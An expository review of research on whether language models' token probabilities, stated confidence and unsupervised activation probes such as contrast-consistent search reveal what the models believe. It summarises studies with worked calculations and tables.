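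A better explanation for these cases is that the models had the information but could not use it well when asked about it. Hu and Levy compare this to the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. A follow-up, *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), attributes this to the extra demands of the question, which are harder for smaller models to meet. Hu and Levy tested small or old models (Flan-T5 had at most 3 billion parameters) and gave them no worked examples. Newer models may do much better at answering.

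Direct probabilities worked well in these experiments partly because the experiments tested grammar. People mostly write grammatical sentences, so what they write is very good evidence of which sentences are grammatical. It is weaker evidence of facts such as the colour of bananas, so the best method for testing grammar may not be the best for testing factual beliefs.

### Do the probabilities still rank answers?

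Even if post-training inflates probabilities, they may still show which answers are more reliable. *Know When You're Wrong* offers some support for this, reporting that further reinforcement learning made Qwen3-4B-Instruct more accurate and left its AUROC about the same, at 0.809. This means a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 81% of the time.

The formula for reward training shows how this can happen. The table below applies it, with β = 0.1, to questions with two possible answers. Each answer's initial probability equals its chance of being right. The last column shows the effect of then raising the temperature to 5.

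| Chance that the best guess is right | Output probability after reward training | The same at temperature 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 0.992 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.9994 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.99996 | 0.88 |

The order is intact, although rounding to two decimal places would make the last three probabilities look almost the same. Raising the temperature also nearly recovers the original chances, which may partly explain why this fix worked for Kadavath and colleagues. Wagner and Abend write that a system trained to choose guarantees nothing beyond its top choice. That is true if nothing keeps the probabilities from approaching 1, but the penalty can preserve more information.

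Output probabilities can rank answers differently from their chances of being right when questions have different numbers of possible answers. Suppose one answer has a 40% chance of being right and each of six others has 10%. With β = 0.1, reward training raises the first answer's probability to 0.93. An answer with a 60% chance and a single alternative at 40% rises only to 0.92. Output probability depends on an answer's lead over the alternatives as well as its chance of being right, so the ranking may be correct on one set of questions and wrong on another.

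Even if these probabilities rank answers by reliability, that doesn't make them degrees of belief. Quiz show contestants who press the buzzer quickly may be right more often than those who hesitate. Their speed would then rank their answers by reliability, but a contestant who takes half a second doesn't therefore have a credence of 0.5. A credence has a particular value, and an AUROC depends only on the order of the numbers, so we can't use it to determine whether a model's credence is 0.6, 0.92 or neither.

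Someone who thinks models have beliefs could answer that the credence is the recovered 0.6 and that the 0.92 only shows how the model acts on it. This view is more plausible, and it fits the forecaster who always says "rain". But it implies that the output probability is not the credence, because a model that always gives the same answer might have a credence of 0.51 or 0.99 in that answer.

It also requires the trained model to have retained an estimate of 0.6, which training doesn't guarantee. A model can choose well if it represents which answer is more likely to be right, even if it doesn't represent how much more likely. An AUROC of 0.809 is evidence that the model retained some information about reliability after training, but it could have done so without representing any particular probability.

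## Confidence that the model states in words or numbers

A user can ask a model how sure it is instead of reading its output probabilities. If the model replies "Canberra, 60% sure", the 60% is a claim about the answer "Canberra". A model that always gives its best guess can write "Canberra" every time and still add "60%". Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction, because the model predicts a probability instead of an outcome. Asking for a probability removes the incentive that pushes output probabilities towards 1. If someone asks the weather forecaster for the chance of rain and rewards accuracy, her best reply is "60%" rather than "rain".

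A confidence number that a model states is also generated text, so it has a token probability of its own. *ConfTuner* (2025), which presents a training method, computes how a model spreads its probability over the numbers 0 to 100 after the word "Confidence:". Suppose a model gives "90" a probability of 0.5, "80" 0.3 and "50" 0.2. Greedy decoding produces "90", the average is 79, and one sampled reply in five gives "50". If the model instead gave "60" a probability of 0.99, it would nearly always state 60% confidence.

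Some researchers ask the model to state its confidence in words instead of numbers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the model ten phrases to choose from, ranging from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). P(True) is a token probability rather than a confidence that the model states.

### How the comparison depends on the prompt

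The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes early work by Lin, Hilton and Evans, who trained GPT-3 to state its confidence as a percentage, such as "61%". Later studies differ on whether stated confidence is better than other measures. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) lists three of them. Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) found agreement among sampled answers better than stated confidence.

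Kim and Kang suspected that part of the disagreement came from where researchers read the token probabilities. They asked five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. With four question sets, this gave 20 combinations. They then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and computed the probability of the same answer after different prompts. Their token score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which doesn't penalise long answers. These are the averages:

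| Measure of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token score after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score with "Answer:" moved to the start of the reply | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token score after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence ranks answers better than the token score measured after the bare question, but worse than the token score measured after the original prompt. Counting only clear cases, changing the prompt changed which measure was better in 8 of the 20 combinations by AUROC, and also in 8 by ECE. The average ECE barely moved because the token score erred in opposite directions after the two prompts. It averaged only 0.149 after the bare question, usually below the models' accuracy, and 0.732 after the original prompt, above their accuracy in every combination.

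Most of the change in ranking came from telling the model to give only a short guess. That instruction made the token score slightly better than stated confidence, even without a request for a probability, probably because it rules out other ways of starting the reply and so makes the token score depend less on phrasing. The shift also appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters, but it was weaker in base models.

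Stated confidence depends partly on an answer's wording, though it should depend only on its meaning. Kim and Kang asked the models to rate answers without saying who had written them. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, the models gave the standard form of the right answer 11 percentage points more confidence than the first listed alternative. They gave the standard form only 6 points more than a plausible wrong answer from another model, and the wrong answer got equal or higher confidence in 68% of pairs. The models could recognise absurd answers, though, and gave the right answer to a different question an average confidence of only 18%.

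Stated confidence can also contain different information from token probabilities. In machine translation, a low token probability may only mean that several synonyms would work. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) tested whether two models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, could find the mistakes that human annotators had marked in the models' own translations. On average, stated confidence and token probability did about equally poorly, but the two hardly correlated. The researchers did not tell the models that the translations were their own, so the models were rating the text as a reviewer might.

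### When the model computes its confidence

A model might work out its confidence in an answer only when asked, or it might already have assessed the answer by then. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request to rate the answer. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at the line break cannot depend on the request. If those activations influence the rating, the model must have computed something relevant before it was asked.

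The researchers took the model's activations at the line break after an answer given with low stated confidence and copied them into the same position in a run with high stated confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the text was unchanged, and copying in the other direction raised it. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence had much less effect, and swaps at the position just after the line break didn't show this pattern. The effect at the line break was strongest at layer 26 of 62. Swaps at the position just before the rating worked only in later layers. This suggests that the model stores an assessment right after the answer and retrieves it when it writes the rating.

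To trace the route, Kumaran and colleagues used a shorter prompt and stopped the last position from attending to the line break. This changed up to 21% of the ratings. Blocking its attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking its attention to an unrelated position did. The stored assessment therefore matters, but an effect of this size leaves room for other routes, which Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge may exist.

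Stated confidence must draw on something besides the answer's token probabilities. In the same study, six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Changing the activations just before the answer, which produce its first token, had no effect on stated confidence. Stated confidence was still less accurate than the answer's average logprob, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

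### Accuracy and stated confidence in the activations

A model's stated confidence may not reflect any information it has about its own accuracy. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for both in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe on activations from before a model began to answer a question, to predict how often its sampled answers would be right. In the base model Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rate. They trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating.

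Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between these two probes was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents how likely it is to be right separately from the confidence it states, and that overconfidence is a failure to read out information the model has.

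The cosine alone is weak evidence for this. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal, and orthogonal directions can still carry the same information. For example, if the first two numbers in every activation vector were always equal, a probe that read only the first would give the same scores as a probe that read only the second, even though their cosine would be 0. The cosine reached 0.26 when Miao and Ungar instead computed the directions by subtracting average activations. The better evidence is that a probe can predict accuracy well while the model's statements are badly calibrated.

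When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar think that reasoning about the problem interferes with judging confidence. But their prompt asked for the rating first, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The wording of the request may therefore explain the change.

Miao and Ungar also changed stated confidence by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model writes. The vector was the difference between the average activations at high and low stated confidence. On mathematics problems, adding it raised Mistral-7B's average stated confidence from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered it to 23%. They then used the first probe to estimate the model's accuracy on each question and steered the stated confidence towards that estimate. This reduced the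 ECE from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B, from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B.

These results show that the activations contain enough information for much better statements of confidence, but not that the model can use this information by itself. The researchers extracted it with a probe trained on graded answers and then made the model write the result.

### Training a model to state its confidence

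Small instruction-tuned models often give nearly the same high number for every answer. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 4B reported near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, although only 57.2% were right. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, close to chance, while a probe on the last layer reached 0.805.

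Cacioli tried to correct this by fine-tuning the model on its own answers. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and set the target confidence by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. His preregistered plan kept only the questions that the model usually got right, so nearly all the targets were high, and the AUROC fell to 0.509. When he included the other questions, it rose to 0.774. As a control, he shuffled the targets among the questions, and the AUROC was 0.501. This suggests that the model had to learn which answers should get low confidence, and that practice in writing varied percentages was not enough.

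The successful version was not part of the registered plan, and it lowered the model's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. The model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it said 5% and 77% of the time when it said 95%. It had learned to sort its answers into two groups, but its numbers were too extreme for both.

Reasoning models also tend to state high confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested three small ones on mathematics problems, and each stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its replies. One remedy is reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on the stated confidence c as well as on whether the answer is right (z = 1) or wrong (z = 0):

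reward = z − (c − z)²

If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected reward is p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c², which is highest at c = p. With p = 0.6, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% and about 0.24 if it states 95%. Giving bad answers with honest low confidence doesn't help either, because the expected reward at c = p is p², which rises with accuracy.

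In practice, the model learns only from numbers that it actually writes. If it says "60%" once in a thousand replies, the reward rarely has a chance to reinforce it. Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model first on replies with confidences spread evenly over the whole range. These are their results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight mathematics tests and eight tests of other kinds:

| Further training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
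|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| Reward that includes confidence | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Fine-tuning first, then the same reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The fine-tuning stage also reduced the ECE and raised the AUROC for four other reward methods. But all the training questions were mathematical, and the improvement carried over only partly to the other tests. On those, the best model's confidence was still off by 18 percentage points on average. Much of a model's skill at stating its confidence may therefore be limited to the subject it was trained on.

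### Should hedging match repeated answers?

Most users never ask for a percentage, and judge a model's confidence from phrases such as "I think". Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a standard for such hedges. For a reply that makes one claim,

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim, judging only by the reply's wording. Confidence is the share of 20 newly sampled answers that do not contradict the claim. If a model's reply gives someone's birth year as 1961 without hedging, and 8 of the 20 new answers give another year, decisiveness is 1, and confidence and faithfulness are both 0.6.

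Yona and colleagues tested five models from the Gemini and GPT families on two sets of factual questions. They averaged the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally, so a model that never hedges scores 0.5. Without special instructions, none of the models hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra, but the models often hedged on consistent answers and not on inconsistent ones. *MetaFaith* (2025) likewise found that models without such an instruction sounded decisive whatever their confidence or accuracy.

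Wagner and Abend use the example of Mark Bils's date of birth to criticize this standard. If a model gives the same best guess in all 20 samples, the formula sets its confidence to 1 and lowers its score for adding "I'm not sure", however doubtful the guess is. They call the comparison a "category error". They grant that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated today, but think better training can fix this.

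In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) say that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, whether or not the answer is right. They argue that this is achievable because the stated confidence has to match only the model's own behaviour, whereas nobody has found a reliable way to separate a model's true answers from its false ones. In their simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, a model that had to cut its errors from 25% to 5% by declining to answer would also withhold 52% of its right answers. If it hedged instead, it could give those answers with a warning.

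Wagner and Abend are right that repeating an answer doesn't make it true, but their objection is weaker when the answers conflict. If 8 of 20 replies contradict the other 12, at most 12 can be right, so a user who receives one of the 20 at random should not be told it is certain. Yona's standard is therefore good at finding missing hedges but bad at identifying unnecessary ones. A model that followed the standard perfectly could still mislead users, since few of them would take "I am confident" to mean "I would say this again".

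### Reading an internal state or imitating doubt

People express doubt more often about obscure subjects, and a model could learn to do the same based only on the question. Yona, Geva and Matias warn that training might teach a model to hedge whenever a prompt contains a rare name. Such hedges would often be appropriate, because models make more mistakes about rare names. But two models that could answer different questions correctly would still hedge on the same ones.

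The swaps by Kumaran and colleagues show that stated confidence depends on a state the model forms while processing the answer, but they don't show what that state represents. It could be an estimate of the model's own reliability or a judgment of how plausible the answer looks, which a model can make about anyone's answer. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process counts as introspection in a strong sense.

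Stated confidence could also come from both imitation and an internal state. A model might rank its answers by an internal assessment but take the numbers from human habits, so that a weak answer gets "85%" and a strong one "95%". Its AUROC would then be good and its ECE bad. This can't be the whole explanation for Gemma 3 4B, because its AUROC was close to chance.

Comparing models with different knowledge on the same questions is one way to separate the two explanations. If a model's stated confidence reflects its own state, it should predict that model's successes better than it predicts another model's. Kadavath and colleagues found a small difference of this kind, but in P(IK), a specially trained output, rather than in confidence that the model writes out.

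Researchers could also change what a model knows without changing the question. They could take a list of obscure people and train the model on the birthplaces of half of them, and on unrelated facts about the other half so that all the names become equally familiar. The training text would not express any confidence. If the model then stated higher confidence only about the birthplaces it had learned, the wording of the question and the familiarity of the name couldn't explain the difference.

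A further test would be to steer the model's activations along the direction that predicts accuracy and see whether its stated confidence changes. Miao and Ungar steered along the direction for stated confidence, which would change the stated number whether or not the model normally takes its own accuracy into account.

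## Contrast-consistent search

Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe, like most probes, learned from answers that someone had graded. This limits such probes to questions people can answer reliably, and if the graders share a mistake, the probe may learn to score statements by what people believe. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find out what a model holds true without labels. They also didn't want to rely on the model's outputs, because a model that imitates people repeats their errors, and a model trained on human ratings may make errors that the raters can't detect.

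Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction in a language model's activations that follows a rule about truth: exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. Applying this rule doesn't require knowing any answers, and Burns and colleagues expected few other features inside the model to follow it.

### How the method works

The researcher collects yes-or-no questions and turns each into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both, and the researcher records the activation vector at the last token of each.

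The two vectors differ partly because one text is true and the other false, and partly because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that gave 1 to every "Yes" text and 0 to every "No" text would follow the rule perfectly without distinguishing true texts from false ones. To prevent this, the researcher averages the vectors of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts.

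A linear probe then converts each vector into a score between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the sum of two losses as small as possible:

consistency loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence loss = min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two scores add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving every text 0.5, so the confidence loss pushes one of the two scores toward 0.

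Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" text 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Two scores of 0.5 would have a total loss of 0.25. To answer the question, the researcher averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no), which gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. This is above 0.5, so the answer is yes.

But the losses don't determine which side means "true". If the probe gave 0.2 to the "Yes" text and 0.9 to the "No" text, the total would still be 0.05. A probe that gives high scores to all the false texts can therefore have the same loss as one that gives high scores to all the true ones. Burns and colleagues used labels to compute the accuracy both ways and reported the higher figure. They also describe a way to tell the sides apart without labels. If "Cats are mammals" and "Paris is in Spain" fall on opposite sides, exactly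 one is true, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. Whichever side that statement falls on is the false side.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Each dataset had equal numbers of both answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many of the questions had little to do with facts about the world. For a film review, for example, the "true" text was the one that correctly called the review positive or negative.

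They compared CCS with zero-shot answers, which they got by taking the more probable answer without giving the model any worked examples. Some models favoured one answer regardless of the question, so the researchers shifted the threshold until each answer won half the time. They call this calibrated zero-shot, though it has nothing to do with whether probabilities match accuracy. They also trained an ordinary probe on labels, as an upper limit for what CCS could achieve. These are the accuracies in percent:

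| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The average leaves out the sixth model, T0, because its training included nine of the ten datasets. T5 alone accounts for more than half of CCS's four-point advantage. CCS was 12.5 points less accurate than the labelled probe, so it missed a lot of information in the activations.

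A CCS probe trained only on Amazon product reviews had an average accuracy of 71.8% on other datasets, slightly better than probes trained on each dataset separately. This suggests CCS found something more general than positive sentiment. In another test on Amazon reviews, the researchers arranged the text so that DeBERTa's outputs at the last token were unlikely to reflect the answer. Reading those outputs gave an accuracy of 71.6%, while CCS reached 93.7%.

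In the best-known experiment, Burns and colleagues tried to mislead the model by putting a series of absurd answers before each question, including one that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seemed to still represent the right answers internally while its outputs imitated the absurd ones.

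The evidence for this interpretation is thin. The misleading text had little effect on most of the other models, and zero-shot accuracy across the five models in the table fell by less than two points. Correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so UnifiedQA may have done worse because the prompt was unusual, not because it was imitating someone who gets things wrong. The result also depended on which of UnifiedQA's activations CCS used. CCS kept its accuracy with activations from the encoder, which reads the text, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% with those from the decoder, which writes the answer. That drop was nearly as large as the drop in zero-shot accuracy.

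### Arbitrary features can follow the rule

Many features besides truth follow the rule about negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" text 1 and the "No" text 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse when the number is odd. The two scores always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both losses are zero. The averaged answer then shows only whether the number of letters is even.

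A second theorem covers real probes, which give scores between 0 and 1. It uses a corrected confidence loss, because the original one rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1. The corrected loss is the square of the smallest of p(yes), p(no), 1 − p(yes) and 1 − p(no). For the pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the smallest is 0.1, so the confidence loss is 0.01. The consistency loss is also 0.01, which makes the total 0.02.

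Replacing each score with 1 minus itself gives 0.1 and 0.8. The total loss is still 0.02, but the averaged answer changes from 0.85 to 0.15, or from yes to no. The same replacement can be made for any selection of questions, so for every probe and every list of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has the same loss.

The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, and there may be no weights that let it detect whether a question has an even number of letters. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the feature CCS finds depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, so they tested whether it finds the wrong feature in practice.

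### Banana, Shed and Alice

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On average, CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, while others, which differed only in their random starting weights, did not. A probe trained on labels still classified the reviews well, so the activations still contained information about whether a review was positive.

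This is surprising because both texts in a pair end with the same word, so its effect should cancel out. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) explains why it may not. A model can represent a combination of features, such as "positive" followed by "Banana", as a separate feature. Suppose that, along some direction, the "positive" text is 3 units above the "negative" text in every Banana pair, but only 1 unit above it in every Shed pair. Subtracting the group averages removes the average difference of 2 units, leaving +1 for the Banana pairs and −1 for the Shed pairs. The two texts in each pair now lie on opposite sides, as the losses require, but which one is higher depends only on the added word.

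A second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then stated at random either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With an instruction-tuned version of T5, Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similar result.

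The CCS probes may have found Alice's beliefs, or, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, they may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text. CCS failed to find the right answer either way, but only the first explanation would show that it can find a character's view instead of the model's.

They also tested a case where Alice does not state her opinion. The prompt explained that she dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for a text about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the wrong answer she would give for new texts about companies, while getting most other topics right. Simpler methods that also use no labels were much less affected. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three other models.

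The wording of the texts also makes this result hard to interpret. They ended with sentences such as 'Alice says "Choice 1"'. If Alice always picks the wrong topic for companies, this sentence is true exactly when choice 1 is the wrong topic. A probe that tracked the literal truth of the sentence would therefore give the same result as one that tracked Alice's point of view.

### How much the negation rule contributes

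Burns and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't use the two losses. They subtracted one vector from the other in each pair and computed the top principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. Sorting the pairs by their position along it gave an average accuracy of 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed on individual questions more often than their accuracies alone would predict. They cite Emmons, who concluded that most of CCS's success comes from building pairs that differ in little except truth.

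In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7B using each of the two CCS losses separately. With only the confidence loss, average accuracy on five datasets ranged from 81% to 100%, close to the 87% to 100% of full CCS. With only the consistency loss, which expresses the rule about negation, average accuracy ranged from 60% to 70%.

They explain that a probe can satisfy the consistency loss by reading a direction along which the activations hardly vary. All the scores are close to 0.5, so each pair adds up to about 1, but the scores contain no information. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. Truth is often one of those directions because the two texts in a pair are otherwise so similar.

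Schouten and Bloem therefore look for a direction along which the two vectors of each pair cancel out while the individual vectors vary a lot. This has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on random starting weights. The solution also ranks directions and gives each a score for how well it fits. If the first score is much larger than the rest, the pairs differ in one main respect, but if several are large, something besides truth may be involved.

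This helped explain why CCS did badly on COPA, the test of causes and effects. CCS averaged 59% there, compared with 99% on statements about which country a city is in. The best-fitting direction on COPA tracked sentiment. For "A man cut in front of me in the long line", it separated "I confronted him" from "I smiled at him". The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time. The method can therefore reveal several candidate directions, but someone still has to examine examples or use labels to find out which one represents truth.

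### Removing distractions

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractions before training the probe. They averaged the two vectors of each pair, which cancels out the difference between the true and the false text, and used a program to cluster these averages by similarity. In the Banana and Shed experiment, each word would ideally form its own cluster. They then subtracted the group averages separately within each cluster. In the numerical example, this means subtracting 3 units from the Banana pairs and 1 from the Shed pairs, which removes the distraction entirely. The method works without identifying the distraction in advance.

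They repeated the experiments on Mistral-7B, using random words from a dictionary in place of "Banana" and "Shed". These are the accuracies in percent, without and with cluster normalisation:

| Method | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53 → 77 | 56 → 77 |
| Top principal component | 51 → 81 | 68 → 69 |
| Probe trained on labels | 94 | 85 |

Cluster normalisation made a large difference in three of the four comparisons. But in the experiment with Alice, few of the original CCS probes on Mistral-7B had predicted her opinion, and most were close to chance. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the method can replace a character's view with the model's own.

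Cluster normalisation may also help only with distractions that form clear clusters. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B compare a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. They added a sentence saying that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Cluster normalisation gave no appreciable improvement, possibly because the professor's answer was a different number for each problem, so the prompts had no repeated phrase to group them by.

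### Negation as a distraction

The two statements in a pair can also differ in whether they contain "not", and models represent this separately from truth. Using statements about cities, Schouten and Bloem found three perpendicular directions in Llama-2-7B. One separated true statements from false ones, another separated statements by whether they would be true without the negation, and the third showed whether a negation was present. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) avoids this difference by using pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", which differ in truth but contain no negation.

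Polarity-aware CCS checks how a probe handles opposite statements. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) pair a harmful statement with a safe one, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". They add "Yes" and "No" to both and score all four texts with a CCS probe. One of their two measures is the contradiction index:

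CI = p(safe, yes) × p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) × p(harmful, no)

Suppose the probe scores the safe statement 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", and the harmful statement 0.14 with "Yes" and 0.86 with "No". The index is then 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86, or about 0.20. If the probe instead scores both statements high with "Yes" (0.85 and 0.88) and low with "No" (0.15 and 0.12), the index is about 0.77.

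As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". On the larger models, this changed the index by 0.32 on average, while switching between two ways of constructing the pairs changed it by only 0.07. The probes were therefore sensitive to the meaning of "not". The method wasn't meant to make probes more accurate, and it can't show whose view a probe has found. In an illustration by Sadiekh and colleagues, a model that accepts safe statements has an index of 0.17, and one that accepts harmful statements just as consistently has 0.20. A model depicting a consistent bigot could therefore do nearly as well as one that rejects bigotry.

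### Tests on more realistic distractions

Canavan and colleagues compared CCS with several other methods for getting answers from a model without task labels. Adding the professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually changed it by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion is more prominent in the activations.

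They also used a set of political statements, each labeled for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method matched political leaning, as it should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except combinations of many principal components still matched political leaning better than correctness.

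Some of these methods use the model's output probabilities instead of its activations, so the problem isn't specific to CCS. In another test, with Llama 3.1 70B, the methods' scores were about as confident for political value judgments as for solutions to mathematics problems. An ideal truth score would be near the middle for a claim that is neither true nor false. Adding labelled examples from an easy task (comparing the sizes of numbers) or combining many probes helped in some cases but not reliably.

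Methods like CCS are most useful when there are no labels, but without labels a researcher can't measure how often the probe is right. Canavan and colleagues used labels even to decide which side of each probe meant "true". On a question that people can't answer, a researcher might be unable to tell a probe that tracks political leaning from one that tracks truth.

### The model's view or a character's

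A language model has to represent different points of view to predict what different people write. To someone who believes that the Earth is flat, "Is the Earth flat? Yes" is true and "Is the Earth flat? No" is false. A probe that reads this point of view can have a loss of zero, just like a probe that reads the truth. Adding more logical rules, such as the one for statements joined by "and", wouldn't help distinguish the two probes, because a person can be wrong about the Earth and still be consistent.

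Some evidence suggests that models represent several points of view at once. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Zhu and colleagues on short stories in which the main character may have a false belief. Probes trained on labelled examples could accurately read both what the character believed and what was true in the story. Schouten and colleagues left texts about specific people out of their own experiments to reduce the risk of finding those people's beliefs. Even so, unrelated sentences placed before a statement changed their probes' scores.

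Cluster normalisation can't solve this problem, as Laurito and colleagues acknowledge. They tested it on statements that included common misconceptions, using three versions of the prompt. The first only asked whether the statement was true, the second added instructions to take each claim literally and avoid common myths, and the third attributed these instructions and the answers to a Professor Smith. CCS alone had accuracies of 66%, 73% and 76% respectively, compared with 65%, 74% and 76% with cluster normalisation. Within each version, every prompt had the same introduction, so the clustering had nothing to separate.

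Farquhar and colleagues had found a similar effect of the prompt, and argue that such instructions shouldn't matter to a method that detects knowledge. But most of the improvement in Laurito and colleagues' test came from the instructions without the professor, so the model may not have switched to a better-informed character. Burns and colleagues note that CCS works only if the model evaluates whether the text is true, and the instructions may have made it do so more clearly. However, a probe trained on labels reached 81% with all three prompts, so the model's activations contained the relevant information each time.

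Burns has replied to the general objection by arguing that a model probably has only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and work out which one is the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a good predictor of internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitious people and many celebrities.

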